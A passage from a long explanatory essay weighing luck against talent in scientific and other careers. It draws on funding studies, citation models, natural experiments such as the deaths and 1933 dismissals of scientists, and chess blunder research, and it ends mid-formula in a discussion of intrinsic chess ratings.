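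In a much larger study, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) analysed more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. Early winners again did better later, and the study suggests this was mainly because they applied more often, not because reviewers favoured them. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, though, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers got later funding. That gap is far smaller than in the Netherlands and could be due to chance alone.

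Bol and colleagues also compared publications and citations. These rose steadily with an applicant's rank, before and after the competition, but did not jump at the funding cutoff. Winners received a disproportionate share of money and posts, yet did not measurably produce more or better-cited science than the people who had just missed. This is good evidence of cumulative advantage in careers, but it counts against the idea that early funding luck explains why some scientists have so many more citations than others.

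### A simulation in which luck beats talent

In *Talent vs Luck* (2018), Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda argue that chance explains most extreme success. In their simulation, 1,000 people have talents that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital and stays in one place for 40 simulated years, while 500 lucky and unlucky events move around at random. An unlucky event halves the capital of anyone it reaches, and a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to that person's talent.

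At the end of a typical run, the richest 20 people owned 44% of the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune, 40,960 units, went to someone with a talent of 0.60.

The rules make this result almost inevitable. Talent varies by only a sixth of its mean, offers no protection against bad luck and does not bring more opportunities. People also meet an average of only 1.35 lucky events and 1.66 unlucky ones in a working life, too few for luck to even out. Suppose instead that two people with talents of 0.6 and 0.8 each met 50 lucky events and 50 unlucky ones. On average, the first would exploit 30 of the lucky events and the second 40. Those ten extra doublings would leave the second with about a thousand times as much.

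Pluchino and colleagues also misread one of their graphs. Over 10,000 runs, the talent of the most successful person in each run followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and an SD of 0.09. They took the curve's fall at high levels of talent as proof that luck matters more than talent, but it falls mainly because so few people are highly talented. Dividing the curve by the number of people at each level shows that a person's chance of winning rises until talent is about 0.95, a level hardly anybody reaches. Someone with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to come first as someone with a talent of 0.6.

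More talent still improved a person's prospects. On average, the most talented person in each run finished with about 63 units, and people of average talent with about 33. An investor choosing beforehand should therefore have backed talent, but should have expected about twice the return rather than a thousand times.

The simulation also compared ways of distributing research money. Without funding, 32% of people with a talent above 0.7 finished with more than the 10 units they started with. Giving everyone one unit every five years raised that to 69%, while giving five units each to the most successful quarter raised it only to 41% and cost more. However, the measure favours equal shares because it counts how many talented people finish with a gain, regardless of its size.

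### Luck and the stable factor in scientific careers

Scientists' careers provide better evidence than a simulation, because scientists publish many papers and we can see whether the same people keep succeeding. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations in its first ten years and looked at where each physicist's most-cited paper fell in their sequence of publications.

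A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for his first paper, and John Fenn won one in chemistry for work he published after Yale had made him retire. Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper within 20 years of starting, but shuffling the citations among each person's papers left that pattern unchanged, so the timing depends on when people publish most.

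One explanation would be that all papers are draws from the same lottery and that some physicists simply buy more tickets. The data contradicted this. Some physicists had consistently well-cited papers and others with equally many papers did not. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

citations of a paper = Q × p,

where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is a new random draw for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everybody. Both turned out to be roughly lognormal. The variance of the logarithm was 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so differences between scientists account for 18% of the variation between papers, and p for the other 82%. A paper one SD above the median on p gets 2.6 times the citations, while a scientist one SD above the median on Q gets 1.6 times as many per paper.

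The factor p includes everything that differs between one scientist's papers, such as whether she spent three years on the work or three weeks. Q includes everything that stays the same, which may be a famous university, a crowded speciality or a habit of working with well-known people. The 82% to 18% split is therefore not a split between luck and ability. Sinatra and colleagues looked for a simple cause of Q and didn't find one. The physicists they studied had all lasted 20 years in the profession, which probably narrowed the differences in Q.

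Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) found a different balance in *Success and luck in creative careers*, which applied the same model to more than four million scientists, authors, musicians and film-makers. In all 28 fields, p accounted for a little over half of the variation, from 51% in classical music and hip-hop to about 55% in astronomy. Many people in these samples have few works, so their estimated Q includes some of their luck.

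The film results show how much Q can reflect besides ability. The study measured a film's success by the number of ratings it had from users of the film website IMDb. Christopher Nolan has the highest Q of any director, at 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who made *Casablanca*, has 4.8. Janosov and colleagues attribute the success of *Casablanca* to luck, but few of today's internet users have seen Curtiz's other films, which number well over a hundred and include many silent ones.

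A more basic objection is that Q may not exist. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that chance could also produce the pattern. In an older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them, so papers with many citations gain more. That model could not explain why some scientists have many successful papers, but the 2021 paper reports that an improved version can. In the physicists' careers, papers published after a scientist's biggest hit did no better than those before it, which is some evidence against fame as the main cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because a hit may also draw readers to the author's earlier work.

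### How much one could have predicted

The physicists' data allow a rough estimate of how much inequality one could have foreseen. If one knows a scientist's first n papers, the share of the variation in their average (log) citations that reflects Q is

0.21n / (0.21n + 0.93).

This is 18% after one paper, 53% after five and 82% after 20. Putting it into the lognormal formula gives the share of expected citations that would go to the next papers of the top 1% of scientists, if they were ranked before those papers appeared.

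| What one knows | Top 1% share |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the scientists | 1.0% |
| One earlier paper by each | 1.7% |
| Five earlier papers by each | 2.3% |
| Twenty earlier papers by each | 2.8% |
| The exact value of Q | 3.1% |
| How many citations each new paper received | 10% |

The last row shows observed performance, and the other rows show predicted performance. Someone who knew every scientist's Q exactly would expect the top 1% of scientists to receive three times their proportional share of citations, but the top 1% of papers receive ten times theirs. Most of the inequality between individual papers therefore can't be predicted from citation records alone, though someone who read the papers might predict more of it.

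Luck matters much less over a whole career, because good and bad draws of p tend to cancel out. The typical physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers. With that many, luck accounts for only about 7% of the variation in total citations, and Q and the number of papers account for the rest. So if progress depends on the sum of many contributions, researchers' records predict fairly well who will contribute most. If progress depends instead on a few extraordinary papers, luck plays a much larger part in who writes them.

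Luck and Q also multiply. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a physicist with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one of them to get 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect one to get 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

80,000 Hours similarly judges that future output is probably still heavy-tailed in some important fields, though less so than past output suggests. The clearest evidence comes from science and includes a link between Mathematical Olympiad scores and later publications. Where output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, someone who would be at the 80th percentile in one field could multiply their expected output several times by moving to a field where they would be at the 90th or 95th. They would gain little from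 the move if the heavy tail came from luck.

### Kulveit's gold prospectors

In an online discussion about whether a charity should have staff search for the individuals who will most shape the future, the researcher Jan Kulveit raised a general objection to treating unequal impact as evidence of unequal people. One participant reprinted the discussion as *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact*. Kulveit asked readers to imagine prospectors wandering at random over a landscape where the sizes of gold deposits follow a power law. Their earnings will also follow a power law, and with the 80/20 exponent, the luckiest 1% will own about half the gold. Studying the richest prospectors, or looking for the next one like them, would be pointless because they were only lucky.

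Ben, who reprinted the exchange, replied that great thinkers do not fit this pattern, since Richard Feynman made breakthroughs in several branches of physics and pure luck would not explain such repeated success. This argument works only if people succeed repeatedly more often than chance predicts. If one prospector in 100 makes a big strike in any decade, then by chance alone one in 10,000 will do so two decades running, or 100 in a million. Settling the question therefore takes more than a few famous examples. The data on physicists are enough to settle it, and they show more consistency than chance alone would produce.

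Kulveit meant the prospectors only as one extreme. At the other extreme, a field's problems are ordered by difficulty, and the most able person solves each one as it comes within reach. He used Einstein to show how hard it is to recognise ability in advance. Others had already written down the equations of special relativity, and Einstein's contribution was to take them literally as a description of space and time. Kulveit doubted that any selection process would have picked an obscure patent clerk for that habit of mind.

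After reading the study by Sinatra and colleagues, he still thought that scientists come across valuable ideas by chance, but now believed that some are better at developing them, so an exceptional discovery takes both skill and luck. He also withdrew his guess that the balance between skill and luck differs greatly between fields. He found it encouraging that one can estimate a scientist's Q after about 20 papers, although by then most scientists have already won or lost the early grants and jobs that a talent scout would hope to influence.

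The better an organisation can predict who will succeed, therefore, the more narrowly it should select. Kulveit gave the example of an organisation with 1,000 applicants. If it can judge them very well, it should give 20 individual support. If its judgement is merely good, it may achieve more by inviting 100 to workshops. If its judgement is much better than chance but not good, an online course for 400 may be best. Greg Lewis, another participant, answered that ordinary measures such as school and university results predict later success fairly well. He added that intensive help for a few can still be the better bet if it does far more for each person than a course would.

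Lewis also suggested that a scientist who is only slightly better than her competitors may make most of the great discoveries first. If so, exceptional talent is worth less where it matters mainly that somebody makes the discovery, as with a malaria vaccine.

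## What happens when top people are lost, missed or added

Lewis's malaria example raises the question of who would have done a celebrated scientist's work if she had not, and how much later. Citation counts don't measure this. A direct test would run the same decades with and without her and compare the results.

Researchers can't add or remove top scientists at random to measure their effect, and comparing places that have stars with places that don't would be misleading. Strong departments attract strong scientists, and a field that is about to flourish attracts both talent and money. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the research, such as a fatal heart attack or a racist law, removes or adds people. They then compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere. Suppose a dead scientist's coauthors go from 20 papers a year to 17,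 while similar coauthors of living scientists go from 20 to 18.5. The death reduced their output by about 8%, since 17 is about 8% less than 18.5, and the rest of the fall would have happened anyway.

The answer also depends on whose output one counts. A scientist's death may hurt her coauthors, help her rivals and leave the total unchanged.

### Sudden deaths of eminent scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with a list of 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, who had large grants, many citations, patents or major honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They had 5,267 coauthors in medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these coauthors with coauthors of living stars who had had similar careers up to the time of the death. They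 then counted both groups' papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

After a star died, their coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or 5% excluding papers written with the star. The drop took three or four years to show clearly, and output showed no sign of recovering. The average star had 47 coauthors, so their combined loss equalled about what four of them would normally produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

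The collapse of joint projects explains only part of the loss. Most coauthors had written only one or two papers with the star, on average more than nine years earlier, and those with recent joint work did not lose significantly more. It also didn't matter much whether the star sat on the panels that award federal grants or worked at the same institution. Similarity of topic mattered more, as the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost an estimated 17% or so, and the others 6 or 7%. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

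They also suspected that the death of an ordinary scientist would do less damage. Coauthors of the most-cited stars lost about 11%, against 3% for the rest, but that difference was only weakly significant, and even the less-cited stars belonged to the elite. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, did look at ordinary people. It followed American inventors after a co-inventor died early. Eight years later, the survivors' patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams that had learned to work together, and had little to do with losing somebody of superior talent. Patents and papers are too different to compare the two percentages directly, but a loss of 8% among a star's coauthors is not enough to prove that the star was special.

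Some colleagues may also matter in ways their own papers do not show. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, cites work by Alexander Oettl on people who lose a coauthor. Their losses were large if the coauthor had been very productive, and also if other scientists had considered him very helpful.

### Outsiders who move in

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed topics instead of people, because a study of coauthors can't show what happens to the field as a whole. It covered 452 elite life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61, some after a long illness. For each paper that one of these scientists published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected papers with similar content, without using citations or coauthorship. For example, it found 72 papers related to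 one by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores. This gave 3,076 small subfields, which Azoulay and colleagues compared with 31,142 subfields of living elite scientists.

After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the gain outweighed the loss:

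0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%.

The direct estimate for the whole subfield was a rise of 5.2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 11%. The new work was also unusually good, judged by later citations. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%, but no more than before in the less-cited half.

Most of the growth came from researchers who had hardly worked in the subfield while the star was alive. They wrote about its central topics but drew on literature from outside it. Stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling funding or journals, since only three of the 452 had sat on federal grant panels in their last five years and three had been journal editors. The prospect of competing with a star may have been enough to discourage them. Output by non-collaborators rose by 13% where the star had been more cited than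 the typical star in the sample, and by 4% where the star had been less cited, though the smaller rise could be chance. Growth also tended to be weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, although such comparisons show only a correlation.

In the working paper's abstract, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". Graff Zivin later said in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science." His caution is justified, because the counts leave out the star's own papers. The other researchers in a subfield might go from writing 100 papers a year to 105, but the subfield's total output would still fall if the star used to write more than five. The counts also leave out whatever the outsiders would have written in their old fields.

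### Why coauthors lose and fields do not

The two studies of deaths seem to disagree because they measure different things. A collaborator who switches from yeast to worms reduces the output of the yeast subfield without necessarily producing less overall. Such switches were probably common, since collaborators' output fell by 21% in the star's subfields but by only 8% across all topics in the earlier study. Outsiders could then take over the problems that the star's collaborators had left.

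Both studies also concern established scientists near the end of their careers. By the time they died, their main discoveries were in print, and anyone could use them. So even if a subfield does just as well after a star's death, it might have done much worse if the star had never worked in it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang acknowledged that they could not think of an experiment to show what a field had gained during a star's lifetime.

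### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, the universities lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others lost none. Waldinger used this difference to study how the losses affected those who stayed. His data covered every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

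Contrary to his expectation, Waldinger found no drop in scientists' output after they lost good colleagues from their own department, even when he counted only colleagues with the same speciality. But losing a coauthor of average quality cut a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%, and losing a better one cut it further. The drop appeared only among people who had written together in the previous four years, so some of it was the joint papers they could no longer write. Waldinger points out that scientists of the time often discussed their work in letters to other universities, which may be why colleagues in their own department mattered so little.

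The professors did matter to their students. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, compared mathematics doctoral students whose departments had lost professors with those whose departments had not. A one-SD increase in professor quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of becoming a full professor by 10. The Coles had played down teaching by ordinary scientists, arguing that a few universities trained most Nobel laureates. Waldinger's result partly supports them, since better professors produced more successful students, but it also means that counting a professor's own papers misses much of what she contributes.

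The departments did not recover, even though the dismissals had no effect on their remaining professors. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings, and only the loss of people had lasting effects. Dismissing a star did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. Without them, weaker people filled the empty posts, so a department could decline for decades even while the professors who stayed were as productive as before. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so Germany's loss was not entirely a loss to science.

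### Scientists cut off from the best research

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research without removing the people who produced it. Scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers largely stopped exchanging results, and a boycott of the defeated side continued into the 1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison largely removes the effect of its general disruption.

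Scientists who had relied on foreign work produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Iaria and colleagues found that the most prolific scientists had the largest absolute losses.

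This is better evidence for the Newton hypothesis than the citation tests, which could not distinguish papers that scientists needed from papers they merely mentioned. Here, losing access to the best papers changed what scientists went on to produce. But the result doesn't show how quickly somebody else would have written those papers if their authors had never lived. The comparison is also between levels very near the top, so it reveals little about the middling work that deserves much of the credit under the Ortega hypothesis.

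### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Many of the scientists whom Germany dismissed went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (2014), studied the chemists among them, because companies usually patent chemical discoveries, whereas much physics was secret. They compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and remained high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

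Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, because the émigrés might later have chosen fields that were already growing in America. The chemists had no reason to think about the American market before 1933, and the analysis again showed a substantial increase. Records of more than 500,000 inventors suggest that the increase came from new people entering these fields, since Americans who already worked in them did not become more productive.

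Newcomers entered the chemists' fields when eminent people arrived, but entered the biologists' subfields when eminent people died. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the émigrés brought expertise that was scarce in America and that others could learn from them. The biologists had already published what they knew, and their continued presence may mainly have discouraged competitors. An eminent person could well attract newcomers to a field early in their career and deter them later.

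The next large migration went less well for the hosts. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad after the collapse, about 30% of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had specialised in different areas from American mathematics, so some Americans suddenly faced strong competition and others hardly any. The paper found that Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper.

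The Soviets' own work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output. A likely reason is that the number of university posts and journal pages hardly grew, so one mathematician's success often left less room for another's. By contrast, a chemist with a useful new process could create work for a whole company. Limited journal space also makes the total hard to interpret. If a journal prints 50 articles a year whoever submits them, better mathematicians will improve the articles without adding to their number.

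### Olympiad contestants from poorer countries

Some talented people never enter research at all. To estimate the resulting loss, one needs a measure of people's ability from before their careers diverge. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from many countries attempt the same six problems for a maximum of 42 points. It traces the careers of people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

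Even among these highly selected teenagers, a contestant was more likely with each additional point to earn a doctorate in mathematics, to be much cited and to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018) summarises. Predicted performance therefore varies considerably even at the extreme top, and a two-day exam taken at school age can detect some of the variation.

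Yet contestants from low-income countries later had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. This comparison may well understate the waste, because contestants from rich countries usually have better coaching, and someone who reaches the same score without it is probably more able.

The loss to mathematics is harder to measure. In a reply published in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World’s Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, Agarwal and Gaule conceded that some of these people may have made valuable contributions in other occupations. But they argued that someone with an exceptional gift for mathematics is unlikely to be equally exceptional elsewhere, and that doctorates in other subjects make up for little of the gap. Borjas and Doran's result raises another problem. If the number of posts is fixed, an Olympiad contestant from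 a poor country who becomes a professor displaces someone else, and mathematics gains only the difference between their contributions. That difference could be large if the person she displaces is of average ability for the profession, but comparing contestants with one another does not measure it.

### Encyclopédie subscribers and English craftsmen

Economic historians have asked a similar question about whole towns and counties. Literacy explains little about where the Industrial Revolution took off, which has led many to conclude that education was unimportant at that stage. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) suspected that the education of an elite mattered and that literacy was the wrong measure. To measure this for France, they used a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions from 193 cities to the *Encyclopédie*, the collection of scientific and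 technical knowledge that Diderot and d'Alembert edited.

Cities with more *Encyclopédie* subscribers per head grew faster after 1750, when French industry began to develop, but little or no faster before. More literate cities were richer but did not grow faster, and literacy was not correlated with the number of subscribers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer also found that places with more subscribers had more productive firms in innovative industries. The *Encyclopédie* was expensive, so subscriptions also reflect wealth. But these cities presumably had rich residents before 1750 too, so the timing is evidence against wealth alone explaining the growth.

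In England, the elite who helped the country industrialise seem to have been skilled manual workers. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) examines why some of the 41 English counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s and others did not. Low wages and plentiful mechanical skill, especially in metalworking, explained much of the growth of the textile industry, while literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. The skilled workers included watchmakers and iron founders, who could make a new machine run reliably.

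Such people rarely appear in histories of genius, but they were not average workers. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) describes the wrights who built and maintained complicated machinery as "upper-tail artisanal human capital", meaning craftsmen of top-quality mechanical competence. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers who improved and adapted other people's inventions, and argued that large inventions became profitable only through many small improvements like theirs. On this account, James Watt needed people who could bore an accurate cylinder, and a country without such craftsmen would have got little from his engine.

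The evidence from France and England indicates that a skilled minority mattered more than the general level of schooling. That minority was far larger than Carlyle's handful of heroes. The French cities had an average of about 36 subscriptions each, and most subscribers invented nothing. The finding may also hold only for that period. Squicciarini argues that in the late nineteenth century, when factories used more sophisticated machines, ordinary workers' technical skills became important to French industry as well.

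### Losing one person and losing a group

Only some of these results concern individuals.

| Who disappeared or arrived | Whose output changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One star, by sudden death | The star's coauthors | −8% |
| One star, by any death | Everyone else in the star's subfields | +5%, possibly zero |
| One coauthor of average quality, by dismissal | The remaining coauthor | −13% in physics, −16.5% in chemistry |
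| Several colleagues, by dismissal | Others in the department | None found |
| German-Jewish chemists | American inventors in their fields | +31% |
| Soviet mathematicians | American mathematics as a whole | No large increase |

One can't get the effect of losing a group by adding up the effects of losing its members. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten equally able people work on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any given year. The average wait is then

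1 / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 years.

If one of the ten is lost, the wait is about five weeks longer. At that rate, losing nine would add 45 weeks, but it actually raises the wait to ten years. Single deaths can therefore have small effects even if losing the whole elite would have a large one, as Waldinger's comparison with bombing suggests for departments. Losing many ordinary scientists at once could also have a large effect, but none of these studies measured that.

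An experiment to settle the matter would have to start before any of the participants were famous. It would take young researchers with different levels of predicted performance, give some of them posts and equal resources by lottery, and place them in comparable fields. It would vary how many entered each field, because the tenth able person may have a different effect from the first. After several decades, the experimenters would measure the output of everyone in those fields, the work the newcomers had given up elsewhere and, most importantly, how many years earlier each important discovery arrived.

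Funders that already award some grants by lottery could carry out a small part of this. They could record applicants' predicted performance before the draw and then follow whole fields instead of only the winners. But applicants who lose the draw can stay in science, and many would find money elsewhere. The lottery would therefore measure what extra support for able people adds, which is more useful to a funder, rather than what would have happened without them.

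## What chess shows about good moves and bad moves

A scientist's death or dismissal can show how much she mattered, but usually nobody can say how much each of the thousands of decisions in her career contributed. Chess moves are easier to judge, because chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human and can grade every move a person makes. For positions with only a few pieces left, the grades are exact, because computers have worked out the result of every one. Databases also hold millions of games by players of all standards.

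These records help show whether the best players stand out by finding excellent moves or by avoiding bad ones. CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated* describes a project that used Stockfish, the leading chess engine, to evaluate more than two million positions from 26,000 games played by world champions. Jean-Marc Alliot, who carried out the project, asked whether the better player is one who generally plays better but occasionally makes a serious mistake, or one who never quite finds the best move but avoids major errors.

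Engines express the value of a position in pawns, so +1 is roughly as good as having an extra pawn. *How many mistakes do Grandmaster chess players make?* (Wojcicki, 2020) gives an example in which the best move would have left the player at −0.71, but the move he played left him at −0.89. He lost 0.18 pawns, or 18 centipawns. A player's average centipawn loss is the average of these losses over a game or a career.

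### The Elo scale

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, one of 400 points gives 91%, and one of 800 points gives 99%. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain points, and those who score less lose them. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025), a rating of 1000 corresponds to a bright beginner, 1600 to a good club player, 2200 to a master and 2800 to a contender for the world championship.

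Upsets happen even across an 800-point rating gap. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) analyses a young Thai player's win against the Russian grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. "Super-grandmaster" usually means a rating of at least 2650, so the boy's expected score under the formula was about 1%. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so his real chances were probably better.

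Chess ratings measure only the differences between players. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1400. The rating formula has the same form as the Rasch model of test answers, with the opponent's strength replacing the question's difficulty and 174 points equal to one unit of ability. It therefore has the same ambiguity, since every 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, and one can call that either a fixed step in ability or a tenfold increase.

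The formula is also only approximate. Jordi_Agost's *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves* analysed online games in which each player had three minutes. White players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, while the formula predicts 76%.

### Errors in solved endgames

Computers have solved all positions with a handful of pieces by working backwards. They start from every possible checkmate, find the positions from which a player can deliver one in a single move, then the positions from which a player can force one of those, and so on. The finished table, called a tablebase, gives the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly.

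*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces, including the kings. The positions came from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. Anderson and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded lost positions, where no move can make the result worse, leaving 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

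Blunders became steadily rarer as ratings rose, though the curve flattened near the top. Difficulty had a larger effect. As a simple measure of it, Anderson and colleagues used the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they called the blunder potential, β. The results roughly fitted a model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

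The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When a fifth of the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 1.6% for the amateurs and 0.25% for the tournament players. When nine-tenths are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. The gap between the groups reflects time pressure as well as skill, because many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the whole game.

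A position's blunder potential is the share of possible moves that are blunders. Raising it by 0.2 increased amateurs' blunders by more than a drop in rating from 1800 to 1200 did. Among tournament players, small increases also had a larger effect than the difference between ratings of 2300 and 2700. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

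Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders in a set of 600,000 amateur decisions. Half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program given only the players' ratings was right 55% of the time, and one given only the time left on the clock was right 53% of the time. A program given only the difficulty of the position was right 75% of the time, and adding ratings and time did not improve its accuracy.

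Skill still matters. A player with a 600-point advantage has an expected score of 97%, even though ratings are a weak guide to any single move. Both players face positions of varying difficulty, but the stronger player has a small advantage on every move, and these advantages can add up to near-certain victory. Anderson and colleagues compare this with baseball, where a player's batting average explains very little of the variation in a single turn at bat.

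How well difficulty predicts blunders compared with skill also depends on how much each varies in the data. When Anderson and colleagues looked at one position at a time, players' ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has explained why.

Regan found that difficulty strongly affected the quality of moves in slower games. He estimates a rating for a set of moves by comparing them with an engine's choices. At a 2024 team championship for seniors, players rated 2000 to 2200 made moves that he rated at about 3235 when they spent ten seconds or less, and about 1235 when they spent 10 to 15 minutes. The gap reflects the difficulty of the positions, not harm from thinking longer. Quick moves are often obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and people think for a long time when they do not know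 what to do.

### How often grandmasters blunder

Most positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so researchers studying whole games rely on engines and have to choose how large a loss counts as a blunder. Doliner (2015), in *Grandmaster blunders*, counted moves that lost the equivalent of at least two pawns, according to the engine Crafty. Of 4.9 million moves played in 2014, 1.37% were blunders. The rate was 1.07% for players rated above 2500, roughly grandmaster level, and 0.96% for those above 2775.

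This definition includes many moves that hardly matter. Lichess, a chess website, explains that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but makes almost no difference in a game that is already won or lost. One reader of Doliner's article cited a game in which Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, made a move that lowered his evaluation from +13.7 to +5.9. He was winning easily either way and may have preferred the safer route. The rate of blunders that endanger the result must therefore be lower than 1%, although Crafty had only two seconds per move and may have missed some real ones.

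Blunders are much more common in fast games. In Jordi_Agost's data, players rated 2800 to 2899 lost more than 100 centipawns on 7.3% of their moves, and players rated 800 to 899 did so on 24.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with Doliner's, because the threshold is half as high, the players had minutes instead of hours, and the ratings come from a different pool. Engines also score positions on different scales. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) reports that Stockfish's values were about 1.5 times as large as those of most engines.

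In the blitz data, strong players had a greater relative advantage when neither side was clearly ahead, which is when a mistake was more likely to change the result. In these positions, players rated 1200 to 1299 blundered 3.3 times as often as those rated 2800 to 2899 (14.7% against 4.4%). When players were ahead, the ratio fell to 1.9 (24.5% against 12.7%). Time pressure could cancel a large difference in rating. Players rated 2000 to 2099 blundered on 22.7% of moves in their last ten seconds, slightly more often than players rated 800 to 899 with over two minutes left.

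Another result suggests that blunders matter a lot even among masters. Regan, Biswas and Zhou examined 726,120 positions from tournaments in 2010–2012. They compared positions with equal engine evaluations for a player and found that human players scored 2 to 3 percentage points less when it was their turn to move. Having the move gives a player an opportunity, but also the first chance to blunder. The effect was absent from games between engines, which rarely make such mistakes.

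### Fewer misses or smaller misses

Players can have similar average losses but make different kinds of mistakes. *Centipawn Loss Distribution* (2024) discusses a drawn game from that year's Candidates tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship. Fabiano Caruana made several small inaccuracies and Vidit Gujrathi made one blunder, yet their average losses were roughly the same.

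Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tried to separate these kinds of error. They collected games between players with nearly equal ratings and had an engine evaluate all reasonable moves in each position. They then fitted a model with two numbers for each level of skill. In a form the later papers use, if the best move has probability p₀, the probability of a move that is worse by δ is

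p = p₀^E, with E = e^((δ/s)^c).

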